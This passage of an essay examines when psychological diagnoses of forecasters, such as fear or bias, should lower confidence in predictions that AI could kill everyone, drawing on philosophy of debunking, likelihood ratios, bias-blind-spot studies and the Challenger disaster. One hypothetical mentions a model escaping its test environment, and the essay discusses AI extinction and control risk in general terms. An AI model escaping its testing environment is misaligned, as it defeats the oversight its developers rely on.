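White distinguishes between causes that *block* justification, so that the person never had any, and causes that *undermine* it, so that the person loses it on learning about them.

White opens with the example of his own belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy. He remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. This memory is both a cause of his belief and his ground for it, so merely pointing out the memory wouldn't debunk the belief. Changing the example illustrates each kind of debunking. Suppose White had never heard the baby's name, and believed it was a boy only because he had hoped Tom would have a son. His hope blocks justification from the start, whether or not he knows it caused the belief. Now suppose he does remember the name, but learns that he heard it from a colleague who constantly mixes up other people's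 babies. His belief was justified until he learned this, which undermines the justification.

Egeland builds this distinction into a schema of his own, which starts from the person's reasons:

1. S believes that p on the basis of a motivating reason R.
2. R is not a normative reason to believe that p, or another reason defeats R, or S does not properly base the belief on R.
3. So S's belief that p is unjustified.

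A motivating reason is whatever leads someone to believe something, and a normative reason counts in favor of believing it. If only dread leads the programmer to her prediction, she has no normative reason for it, so she is not justified in making it. If she instead relied on a leaked report of a dangerous test, she had a normative reason, but she loses it when she learns that the leaker made the report up.

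The remaining possibility is that good evidence causes a belief but the person doesn't properly base the belief on it. On some accounts, basing a belief on a reason requires regarding that reason as evidence. Suppose that news of a model escaping its test environment caused the programmer's belief, but she says the incident proves nothing. She may not be basing her belief on the incident properly, even if it is good evidence. Egeland notes that other accounts of basing would not allow such a case.

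In all these cases, the programmer's belief is unjustified because of how she holds it, but she may still have good reasons that she isn't using. Egeland says that to show she has none, a critic would need a more ambitious argument that covers every reason she possesses. The critic would have to show that what she knows about AI does not support her prediction, and that argument would hardly need to mention her fear.

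Kahane makes a similar distinction, but adds a point that helps the critic. Arguments about what is valuable in itself eventually rest on intuition, and someone who loses confidence in an intuition may have nothing else to support the belief. Forecasters seem to be in a similar position, though Kahane doesn't discuss them. Published arguments may persuade a reader that advanced AI could kill everyone, but they don't settle whether the probability is 1 percent, 10 percent or 40 percent. A forecaster who gives a number relies partly on judgment that he can't fully explain. If a critic could show that the number came from dread, the forecaster might have no further argument for it, even if all his published arguments were sound.

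### When learning the cause should change someone's mind

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do after learning that something irrelevant influenced her belief. In *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, Silva (2016) describes White as thinking that this information can never reduce her justification by itself, and disagrees. He imagines Reggie, who believes in God because of other people's testimony and some philosophical arguments. Reggie notices that these reasons mostly convince people with a religious upbringing like his, and realizes that he would not believe in God if he had grown up elsewhere. It would be reasonable for Reggie to become slightly less confident, and Silva argues that we can explain why only by accepting that his justification has decreased.

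Silva also mentions someone who is told that she believes in human-caused climate change only because of the political environment she grew up in. It seems she should then either become less confident or find more support for her belief. She can find that support by reading climate research, and then she should hardly worry about her upbringing. So even if Silva is right, someone who discovers an irrelevant influence on a belief can often regain justification for it by looking at the first-order evidence.

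In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) offers a principle for telling harmful influences from harmless ones. She imagines that in an experiment you watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people. The data seem overwhelming, so you buy your grandmother a puppy. The researchers then tell you that, for half the participants, they hid images in the video that made the data seem convincing. They can't tell you which half you were in.

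You can't reasonably answer that pet therapy works, as the data showed, and that you must therefore be in the half who weren't primed. That answer relies on the judgment you now have reason to doubt. The experimenter doesn't have this problem, because although someone might have secretly primed her too, she has no evidence of it, whereas you know there is a 50 percent chance that you were primed. Vavova concludes that people must revise their confidence in a claim to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent, in her sense, if it doesn't rest on the claim itself or on the arguments and evidence for it.

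She rejects a stricter principle, which would require people to revise a belief whenever they *lack* independent reason to think they are reliable. To satisfy it, you would have to rule out being a brain in a vat without relying on anything you believe about the world. Nobody can do that, so the principle leads to doubt about everything.

If a critic only points out that fear can distort judgment, the programmer can reasonably reply, following Vavova's principle, that he has shown only a possibility. But suppose researchers had asked people about the risk from AI before and after they became parents, and found that their estimates tripled while the evidence stayed the same. The programmer would then have good reason to lower her own estimate. The research on fear and credulity does not come close to showing this about people who forecast disaster from AI. Vavova also leaves open whether a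 person should raise or lower an estimate, because that depends on how the influence works. Someone who learns that she has been refusing to believe bad news should become more worried.

Vavova's main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had thought the two schools equally good. Vavova argues that he therefore had reason to worry, since one group must be wrong and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard group. He could have stopped worrying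 if he had known, say, that a much more charismatic teacher at Harvard had swayed the students there.

AI researchers could be in Cohen's position. A graduate who picks one of two equally good companies on a whim may, a year later, share her new colleagues' view that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. If nearly everyone at the other company thinks the opposite on the same evidence, she should be less sure. But people who study the dangers of AI often choose that work because they are already worried, so a critic can't assume that their workplace caused the worry.

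### Which explanations people find debunking

The philosophers ask when an explanation *should* reduce confidence in a belief. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five online experiments with participants in the United States to study when ordinary people think it should.

In the first study, 173 people read about Michael, who holds a belief such as that God exists or that germs cause some diseases. A brain scan shows activity in a particular region when he expresses the belief. One group read that activity in this region usually accompanies true beliefs, another that it usually accompanies false ones, and a third only that the region is associated with beliefs on that subject. Participants then rated how Michael's confidence should change, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.36 in the group told of true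 beliefs and −0.40 in the group told of false ones. The third group had learned nothing about whether the region was reliable, but their average was 0.83, which means that on average they thought a mere association with a part of the brain should make Michael more confident.

The researchers suspected that people had taken this to mean that his brain was working properly. In the second experiment, they told 107 people that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. Participants still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally (0.75), but not if it was working abnormally (−0.06). In the third experiment, with 258 people, the explanations also included genes, habits of thought and childhood attachment, and the difference was smaller (0.34 against −0.17).

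In the fourth, 196 people read about brain activity linked to belief in God. Being told that the activity came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" raised their confidence (0.39), and being told that it came from a defect lowered it (−0.45). Whether the activity was common or rare made no difference. The researchers had excluded almost as many other people for failing questions about the text, but the results were much the same with those people included.

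None of the experiments was about forecasts, but they suggest how audiences might react to a diagnosis. A critic who calls a forecaster paranoid implies that something is wrong with the forecaster's mind, so listeners will probably discount the forecast. Shermer's explanation, that we inherited a readiness to hear predators in the grass, describes minds doing what they evolved to do, so listeners might become more inclined to believe the forecast. Yet Shermer's explanation gives a better reason to doubt the forecast, because a system that evolved to avoid missing predators should produce many false alarms, whereas "paranoid" may mean only that the critic thinks the fear is excessive. How persuasive people find a diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to how much it should lower their confidence in the forecast.

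In the fifth experiment, 539 people said how they would respond to a scientific discovery that explained either belief in God or atheism. Atheists were more skeptical of a discovery that attributed atheism to abnormal brain activity than of one that attributed it to normal activity. When the discovery explained belief in God, they were more skeptical if the brain activity was normal. Believers showed no clear difference in either case. At least some people, then, seem more willing to accept an explanation based on malfunction when it applies to a view they already reject.

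### How far the probability falls

We can calculate what a successful diagnosis should do to a listener's estimate of the danger. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new technology is catastrophically dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then a forecaster warns her about it. She believes he would warn people about 60 percent of dangerous technologies and 20 percent of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds become 3 to 19, and the probability rises to 3/22, or about 14 percent.

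Then a critic persuades her that the forecaster is so anxious he would have warned people just as often if there had been no danger. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so the warning is no evidence either way, and she should go back to 5 percent.

She may instead be unsure about the diagnosis, as Vavova's participant is unsure whether the video primed her. If she gives the diagnosis a 50 percent chance of being right, she should expect him to warn about 40 percent of harmless technologies, halfway between 20 and 60. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5.

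| What the listener thinks of the forecaster | Warns if danger | Warns if no danger | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He responds to the evidence | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| Even chance that he would warn regardless | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 7% |
| He would warn regardless | 60% | 60% | 1 | 5% |

A psychological diagnosis of the forecaster can cancel whatever the warning added to a listener's estimate of the risk, but it can't lower the estimate below its starting point unless the likelihood ratio is less than 1, meaning that the forecaster is more likely to warn about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. A company that advertised imaginary dangers and concealed real ones would meet this condition. Critics who call AI companies' warnings marketing usually mean only that the companies would issue them whether or not the danger was real,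 which gives a ratio of 1.

The listener does need to check whether her 5 percent already reflects the forecaster's earlier warnings. Suppose she once thought the chance was 2 percent, and raised it to 5 percent because she had heard similar warnings from this forecaster for years. If the diagnosis applies to those warnings too, she should go back to 2 percent.

If she accepts the diagnosis, the forecaster's silence can no longer reassure her either. While she thought that he responded to evidence, she expected him to be silent about 40 percent of dangerous technologies and 80 percent of harmless ones, so his silence would have lowered her estimate from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Once she believes that danger makes no difference to whether he speaks, his silence leaves her estimate at 5 percent.

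### Discounting a person and answering an argument

The listener in this calculation has only the forecaster's word. The result is different if she can assess his argument for herself.

Suppose a dentist looks at a patient's X-ray and tells her that she needs a filling. The patient can't read X-rays, so it matters to her that the dentist earns a fee for every filling. Her brother, who is also a dentist, looks at the X-ray and sees a large patch of decay. The fee makes almost no difference to him, because he isn't relying on the first dentist's word and the fee didn't affect what the X-ray shows.

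In terms of likelihood ratios, the brother already knows what the X-ray shows. If the first dentist based his advice on that X-ray and on nothing else about the tooth, then

P(advice if X-ray and decay) / P(advice if X-ray and no decay) = 1

and hearing the advice should not change the brother's mind at all. The ratio would be the same if the first dentist were famously honest. For someone who has fully assessed the evidence, the forecaster's good reputation matters as little as his bad motives.

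Hardly anyone assesses evidence perfectly. The brother might have missed a faint shadow, so if a good dentist disagreed with him, he would have a reason to look again, though less of one if he knew that the dentist recommended fillings to everyone. A forecaster's word can therefore be a little useful even to an expert, as a check on the expert's own mistakes, and a psychological diagnosis of the forecaster makes it less useful.

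Checking every argument a forecaster gives doesn't reveal what he left out, and a forecaster with a strong motive is more likely to leave things out. A dentist who profits from fillings, for example, might take six X-rays and show the patient only the worst. A psychological diagnosis of a forecaster therefore gives readers a good reason to read the people who disagree with him. If they find that he left out nothing important, his motive no longer matters.

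Warnings about AI usually mix arguments readers can assess with judgments they have to take on trust. A reader can assess Coxon's argument from competition for herself, and it makes no difference whether he is anxious or wants to be famous. She probably can't judge whether existing methods would keep a superintelligent system under control, so she has to rely on people who work on the problem.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the companies will build superintelligence, and accepts an expert's estimate that it would then have a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. She puts the overall risk at

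0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

or 20 percent. Later she learns that the expert's figure came entirely from dread. Without his estimate, she would have put the second probability at 10 percent, which makes the overall risk

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

or 5 percent. So a diagnosis of one person can reduce her estimate by three quarters while leaving Coxon's argument about competition exactly as strong as it was. To weaken that argument, the critic would have to say something about the companies. And if her colleague had studied methods of controlling AI and reached the 40 percent figure on his own, he could accept everything the critic said about the expert's dread and still put the risk at 20 percent.

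## Diagnoses that can be applied to anyone

A diagnosis should lower someone's estimate of a danger only if there is good reason to believe it. A critic who looks for a psychological explanation will nearly always find one. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained that people no longer refuted their opponents, but assumed they were wrong and explained how they had become so silly. He named this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that he will never have to refute anybody.

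Lewis was thinking of the followers of Freud and Marx. In two of his examples, they explain why people hold a belief without addressing whether it is true. In the first, recounted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, a Freudian hears that Elizabeth I was a great queen and replies that people only think so because they have a mother complex. In the second, a Marxist attributes the belief that economic freedom is good to the believer's class.

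Lewis compares this to checking a bank balance. A man does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to work through the sum himself, because studying the man's state of mind won't show whether it is right. The man's psychology is relevant only if the sum is wrong, in which case a wish may explain the mistake.

This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But a friend who is thinking of lending the man money and has only his word for the balance would be sensible to ask whether he tends to exaggerate.

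### Yudkowsky's final caution

Yudkowsky ends his chapter on biases with a similar rule. He warns that every true idea a reader finds uncomfortable "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error." He says that anyone who thinks an opponent has made such an error should therefore first show that the opponent has important facts wrong. If there are no factual errors, he doubts that the psychology matters. He suspects that people like psychology because a little of it lets them join arguments about subjects they know nothing about.

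He gives the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilization. A critic might call the book apocalyptic and say its author is too naive to cope with a complex technological society. That may be fair criticism of a novel, but finding out how often asteroids hit the earth requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

Yudkowsky thinks some accusations of bias are harder to abuse than others. A critic who accuses a forecaster of the conjunction fallacy will naturally go on to list the details that make the forecaster's story less probable. Those details are about the world, and a critic who calls the forecaster hysterical has none to list.

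Yudkowsky has a stake in this rule because he predicts that AI will kill everyone, and the rule makes people like him harder to dismiss. Factual errors are hard to find in claims about the future, so a forecaster could escape psychological criticism for decades.

Yudkowsky benefits from the rule that critics must show someone is wrong before explaining the error psychologically, but rejecting the rule for that reason would be Bulverism. He gives arguments for it that readers can assess without knowing who he is. The rule also protects his opponents, since anyone who wants to call LeCun complacent must first show what LeCun got wrong. Still, Yudkowsky's motive is a reason to check what he has left out, and he has left out readers who have only a forecaster's word to go on. They are entitled to ask how the forecaster arrived at his estimate even if they can't find a factual error. This objection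 would apply equally if Yudkowsky thought AI was harmless.

In the same chapter, he also gives about a dozen psychological reasons why people neglect the risk of extinction. One is that the prospect is so unpleasant that people search harder for arguments against it than for arguments in its favor. Giving these reasons doesn't break his own rule, because he is answering people who ask why so few are doing anything about a risk if it is real. They are already assuming that the risk is real, so he can explain the neglect without using the explanation as evidence of danger.

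### Explaining people who are not worried

The usual explanations of why people predict disaster have counterparts that explain why other people don't. Ng says that people who warn of disaster get attention. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people who build AI get money. Yudkowsky and his coauthor, Nate Soares, imagine an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger but reasons that if he quit, somebody else would destroy the world anyway, and that by staying he at least earns a six- or seven-figure salary.

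Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is overdone. They put more weight on optimism and on a culture that has grown used to risk. Engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious failure within fifty years below 1 in 100,000, whereas Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and continued to build AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that some executives don't fully believe their own warnings, and suspect that around 2015 talk of the end of the world could bring in tens of millions of dollars. This is very close to the accusation that the warnings are marketing. Critics who make that accusation usually conclude that the danger is exaggerated, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the executives underestimate it.

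The wish to witness the climax of history can also be attributed to either side. A critic might see it in Coxon, who warned about AI and resigned. But Elon Musk, explaining why he had decided to build AI despite his fears, said he would like to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly.

Critics who attribute warnings to fear face the reply that they are themselves too frightened to admit the danger. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, makes this case in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It attributes much of the public's disbelief to denial and to "normalcy bias," the tendency to expect that life will go on as usual. On September 11, 2001, for example, survivors waited an average of six minutes before they began to leave the World Trade Center, and about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks.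 PauseAI adds that people like to think of those who give the warnings as a cult or as part of a marketing campaign because these theories are comforting.

The essay asserts that "the correct explanation is that AI is in fact dangerous" and then explains why people can't accept this, which is what Lewis objected to. PauseAI has better replies to the two theories when it points out that many of the scientists who warn about AI have nothing to gain, and that worried people have no single leader and no rituals. Even if those replies succeed, they remove an objection to the warnings without showing that AI is dangerous.

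Loyalty to a group could also explain both predictions of catastrophe and silence about the risk. A critic might say that people predict catastrophe because everyone in their small circle does. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who recalled that admitting to worries about AI was once almost dangerous for a researcher's career. If so, some researchers may have kept quiet to stay in good standing with their profession.

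In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, members of a Boston University research group, diagnose both the people who build AI and the people who oppose it. They think executives have come to believe their own hype because they would benefit if it were true. They also think writers, artists and academics, whose work AI threatens, accept weak arguments against it, partly because opposing AI shows that they are on the right side. Kumar and colleagues consider the arguments about unreliable answers, copyright and the environment weak, and treat extinction as a more serious concern.

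Unlike PauseAI, Kumar and colleagues say plainly that their diagnosis refutes nobody, and they then examine the arguments. On the environment, they calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year. They also quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who said that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers are not neutral about Uber, but they know a lot about driving passengers around a city.

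### Why fitting everyone is a defect

Any of these explanations may be true of somebody, but they are suspect because a critic can so easily find one for any opponent. The philosopher Karl Popper noticed this problem in 1919 as a student in Vienna, where many of his friends admired the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper (1962), in *Popper’s Account of Scientific Theories*, imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian would say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, turning a forbidden impulse into something admirable. An Adlerian would say that both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

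Popper could not think of any behavior that either theory would fail to explain. His friends considered this a strength, but he came to see it as a weakness. He once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it at once, without having met the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience." Popper replied that this case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Admirers of these theories could even explain why people rejected them, by saying that the doubters were repressed or protecting their class interests.

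Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers hadn't seen this shift when they looked in 1919, the theory would have been refuted.

We can put Popper's complaint in terms of probability. Suppose that a shopkeeper asks her assistant about money missing from the till, and he looks nervous. If 80 percent of thieves would look nervous, this may seem to count against him. But if 80 percent of honest assistants would too, the likelihood ratio is

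0.8 / 0.8 = 1

and his nervousness is no evidence that he is a thief. If only 20 percent of honest assistants would look nervous, the ratio is 4, and she has some reason to suspect him.

A sign of bias is evidence of bias only if it is more common in biased people than in unbiased ones. Someone who has concluded that AI may kill everyone will probably look worried, seek publicity and spend time with people who agree, whether bias or good evidence led to the conclusion. Someone who has concluded that AI is safe, for good reasons or bad, may well take a highly paid job building it. Neither person's behavior is much evidence of how he reached his view. A forecaster who raised his estimate whenever his audience shrank and ignored the results of new safety tests would be showing stronger evidence of bias, because an unbiased forecaster would hardly ever do that.

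A Freudian could answer Popper that repression and sublimation are different conditions, so the theory doesn't treat the two men alike. But he decides which condition each man has only after learning what the man did. If he used the theory to predict which man would push the child into the water and which would jump in to save the child, it could be proved wrong, as Einstein's could. A critic who suspects a forecaster of vanity should likewise say in advance what a vain forecaster would do that a modest one wouldn't.

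Forecasts can have the same defect. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) work at the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that people who say this work will destroy the world give them no standard argument to answer. An argument that changes whenever someone answers it would be a bad one, whatever its author's motives. A forecaster who took both good and bad behavior by an AI model as proof of danger would, like Adler, be making every case fit the theory.

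Some biases affect nearly everyone. If most people are overconfident, Hubinger and LeCun should probably both be less sure of their views, but this gives an observer no reason to side with either. Yudkowsky calls research on overconfidence "dangerous knowledge" because people are tempted to apply it only to their opponents. Someone who does this becomes slower to learn from people who disagree, and would have been better off without the research.

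### The bias blind spot

People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

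Students at a leading university might have good reason to think themselves less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with students rating their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travelers at San Francisco airport also considered themselves less biased than the people around them.

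The second group also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the habit of underestimating how long work will take. They thought they were slightly worse than their classmates, though the difference could have been due to chance. Vanity alone would not explain this, since a vain person would presumably deny these faults too. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people recognize the faults they can catch themselves committing. A student knows when he has put off an essay until midnight, but he usually feels he has been fair even when he has judged the evidence unfairly.

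Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for the blind spot, apart from the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of their own bias, although bias mostly works unconsciously. They are also convinced that they see the world as it is, so they infer that anyone who sees it differently is biased. On this account, LeCun could examine his own mind, find only arguments, and conclude that fear explains Hubinger's view. Hubinger could do the same and conclude that LeCun is in denial.

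*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation and two others in two experiments with 1,057 people. One alternative was that people who consider themselves less biased than others really are less biased. The other was that the surveys produce the effect, because participants read that people in general show a certain bias before they give any ratings. Participants who believe this should rate the average person as biased, but they learn nothing definite about themselves.

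The first experiment had 653 participants from Canada and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own bias at 4.20 and that of the average respondent at 4.73, so the blind spot appeared again. If the wording of the survey caused it, people should mostly agree that others are biased and differ more about themselves, and they did. About 74 percent put the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while only about half put themselves there, and their ratings of themselves varied more. Across both experiments, the wording explanation received the most support.

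The participants can't all have been right, since they made up the group they were rating. But they may have accepted too readily what the researchers told them about other people, rather than overlooked their own faults. This could happen outside a laboratory as well. Someone who reads a popular book on bias learns repeatedly that people reason badly, and might then expect bad reasoning from the next person who disagrees with him. Either way, feeling that an opponent is the biased one is weak evidence that he is, and the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has used the blind spot to argue for caution about such judgments.

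### Debunking everyone at once

A critic might respond that everyone is biased, so nobody's opinion about the end of the world is worth anything. Temperament, upbringing and friends shape what everyone expects from the future.

In *The Archimedean Urge* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that arguments this general tend to undermine themselves. She discusses philosophical beliefs, but her reasoning applies here too. Every belief has some accidental causes, as Einstein's did, so a skeptic needs a principle for deciding which origins discredit a belief.

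In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Srinivasan considers the principle she thinks is the skeptic's best hope, that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person formed it in a way that could not easily have led to a false belief. People who absorbed their opinions from their surroundings seem to fail this test, because different surroundings might easily have given them false ones. But people are much more likely to accept this principle if they studied philosophy at Oxford in recent years. If beliefs that depend on such accidents are unjustified, so is the skeptic's belief in his own principle. Srinivasan thinks any other principle he chose would have the same problem.

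A critic who dismisses all forecasts about AI as products of the forecasters' social circles holds a view that can be explained the same way. He presumably learned from somebody that such forecasts are worthless, and he might have thought otherwise in different company.

Srinivasan adds that the skeptic's conclusion could still be true. If a drunk man tells his friend that nobody who has been drinking can judge whether he is fit to drive, he gives the friend a reason to ignore him, but the friend may still be unfit to drive. She also warns that the skeptic may be appealing to standards we already accept. If so, we have a problem even if he can't consistently make the argument himself.

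Her argument doesn't protect a forecaster from a more specific diagnosis. For example, a critic might show that a forecaster copied his estimate from a novel. This criticism relies on the principle that novels are poor sources of probabilities, which the critic can accept without casting doubt on his own beliefs.

Accidents of birth can also leave one person better informed than another. William Paley, an English clergyman who died four years before Charles Darwin was born, believed that God had designed living things. Srinivasan knows about evolution only because she was born later, but she doesn't have to treat her view and Paley's as equally accidental. She can be fairly confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. Similarly, someone who happened to get a job at Anthropic and studied its unreleased models may know more about the danger than other people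 do.

### When one side's bias is better supported

Critics can accuse both sides of bias, but one accusation may be better supported than the other. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, took many years to start worrying about it. In an interview quoted by PauseAI, he said that it is hard for someone's ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and that he thought he hadn't wanted to think about it too much. His account is better evidence of denial than a stranger's guess, but it is one man's recollection, and someone who has changed his mind may judge his earlier self too harshly. Bengio also said that others were probably like him, but his experience isn't evidence about LeCun.

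The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a clearer case. On the evening before its launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. The company advised NASA not to launch. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch without any new data about the seals. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

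A critic could have diagnosed Boisjoly too, perhaps as an anxious man who enjoyed being the only one to see the danger, but that would have been a guess. Boisjoly had inspected the boosters after an earlier cold-weather launch and found blackened grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had leaked past the first one. His warning also went against what his employer's customer wanted to hear. The managers' reversal was much stronger evidence of their motives, because people who are afraid of losing a customer often reverse their advice when the customer is annoyed, and people who care only about safety rarely do.

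Yudkowsky points out that the *Challenger* disaster seems more predictable in hindsight than it was. To prevent it, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals. The explosion therefore doesn't prove that the managers were biased. But they reversed their advice without new data, which would suggest bias even if the shuttle had landed safely. Someone in the room that evening could have noticed the reversal and given the managers' approval very little weight, though they would still have needed the engineers' data to judge how likely the seals were to fail.

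## Whether bias can be shown without judging the prediction

Anyone who watched Thiokol's managers reverse their advice had a reason to distrust them, even without knowing whether the seals would fail. Disputes about doom predictions seldom provide such a clear reason. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) describes four ways people conclude that an opponent is biased, some of which assume that the opponent is wrong.

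In all four, the critic tries to show that someone is biased about a particular claim. By this Ballantyne means that the person tends to form inaccurate or unreasonable views about it. A biased person can still be right on a given occasion. Someone deceived by a demon that fakes everything he sees is unreliable but not necessarily biased. Showing bias is hard, but once the critic has done it, it is usually easy to argue that we should trust the person less on that subject.

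### Starting from the view that the forecaster is wrong

Ballantyne calls the simplest method dogmatic dismissal. Suppose a critic hears that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and reasons as follows:

1. The chance is close to zero.
2. If so, Hubinger is mistaken.
3. Hubinger knows the evidence, is able to judge it, and has not just made a slip.
4. A mistake that none of these things explains is probably due to bias.
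5. So Hubinger is probably biased.

The critic assumes in the first line that the forecast is wrong. Ballantyne objects that this argument works against anyone, including people who know far more than the critic, so the critic would never have to change his mind. Hubinger could use the same argument against LeCun by starting from his own figure and putting LeCun's name in the other lines.

A critic can do better by starting from the evidence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen notes that some members of the Flat Earth Society are very clever and know about the photographs taken from space, and he concludes that these members are "intellectually perverse." To argue this way, a critic needs reason to think that certain evidence compels anyone who has it to hold a particular view, that his opponent has this evidence but doesn't hold that view, and that bias is the best explanation.

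The method works against some forecasters of doom. Anyone who insisted in May 1980 that the nuclear war Leland Jensen predicted had taken place would have been ignoring compelling evidence, and a critic could have said so without any theory of prophecy. But to use the method against Hubinger, a critic would need evidence so strong that no reasonable person who had it could put the risk above 10 percent. A critic with such evidence could publish it without discussing Hubinger's psychology.

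This critic assumes that the evidence doesn't support the forecast, not that the forecast is false. An unsupported forecast can still come true by luck. But he has judged the merits, which he hoped a diagnosis would let him avoid. Ballantyne thinks the method has limited use anyway, because in most disputes people care about, neither side's evidence is that powerful.

### The father at the music contest

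A critic can avoid judging the forecast by starting from the forecaster's circumstances. The philosopher David Christensen imagines that you attend a contest for high-school musicians and become convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat says the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father.

You should now give his opinion less weight because he is Aksel's father. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen defends a requirement known as independence, that your reasons for discounting an opponent's opinion must not rest on the reasoning in dispute. Under this requirement, you can't discount the father's opinion on the grounds that Kirsten played better, since that is what the two of you disagree about. His being Aksel's father is an acceptable reason because someone who heard neither performance could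 also use it.

Christensen is one of the philosophers called conciliationists, who hold that you always have a reason to become less confident when someone as well informed and competent as you disagrees. Other philosophers think that at least one of you can sometimes stay as confident as before. But as Ballantyne points out, both groups allow you to discount an opponent if you have good reason to think he is biased.

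Ballantyne then adds a detail to Christensen's story. Suppose Aksel's father judges music contests for a living and has been trained to avoid bias towards his own students. His training might cancel out the effect of being a father, so you could no longer infer that he is biased. A critic who uses this method therefore needs to show that some factor tends to bias judgments of this kind and that it applies to the opponent. The critic must also not know of anything that counteracts it. Since anyone can meet this last condition by not looking for counteracting factors, Ballantyne suggests requiring an adequate search as well.

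Imagine a researcher whose institute raises most of its money by warning people about AI. A critic can learn this from the institute's accounts without having any opinion about AI. He then has to look for something comparable to the father's training, such as a permanent job that pays her the same whatever she concludes, or reassuring results she published that cost the institute donations. If he searches properly and finds nothing of the kind, he has a reasonable case that she is biased, without assuming that she is wrong.

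Few diagnoses of doom forecasters are this well supported, because it is hard to show that a given factor biases judgments about extinction. We can learn that fathers overrate their children's playing by comparing their opinions with those of other judges. We can't compare forecasts of extinction with the results, so a critic has to rely on evidence from subjects where someone has checked the answers. Relying on such evidence is fairly safe for money, which influences people in many fields. Ballantyne treats climate scientists sponsored by the oil industry as an easy case. It is less safe for fear, because a fear in proportion to the danger may not distort anything.

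A critic can also wrongly decide that a factor applies to his opponent. People tend to explain others' behavior by their character and overlook their situation. In Ballantyne's example, onlookers assume that a cyclist who crashes is reckless, when he may be a good rider who was late for an appointment. Similarly, someone who sees a researcher give five alarming interviews in a week might conclude that she craves attention, when she may only have answered the phone when reporters called. If the factor also applies to the critic, as it would if he sold AI for a living, the argument discredits him too.

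Sometimes a listener should discount the testimony of an unbiased witness. Ballantyne notes that a wise juror knows lawyers look for experts who support their side. The juror may then give an expert's testimony less weight even without reason to think the expert is biased. If a television producer speaks to forty AI researchers and invites the most frightened one onto the program, viewers should not assume her views are typical. They can conclude this from how the producer chose her, without knowing anything about her mind or the danger.

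### The pilot who may lack oxygen

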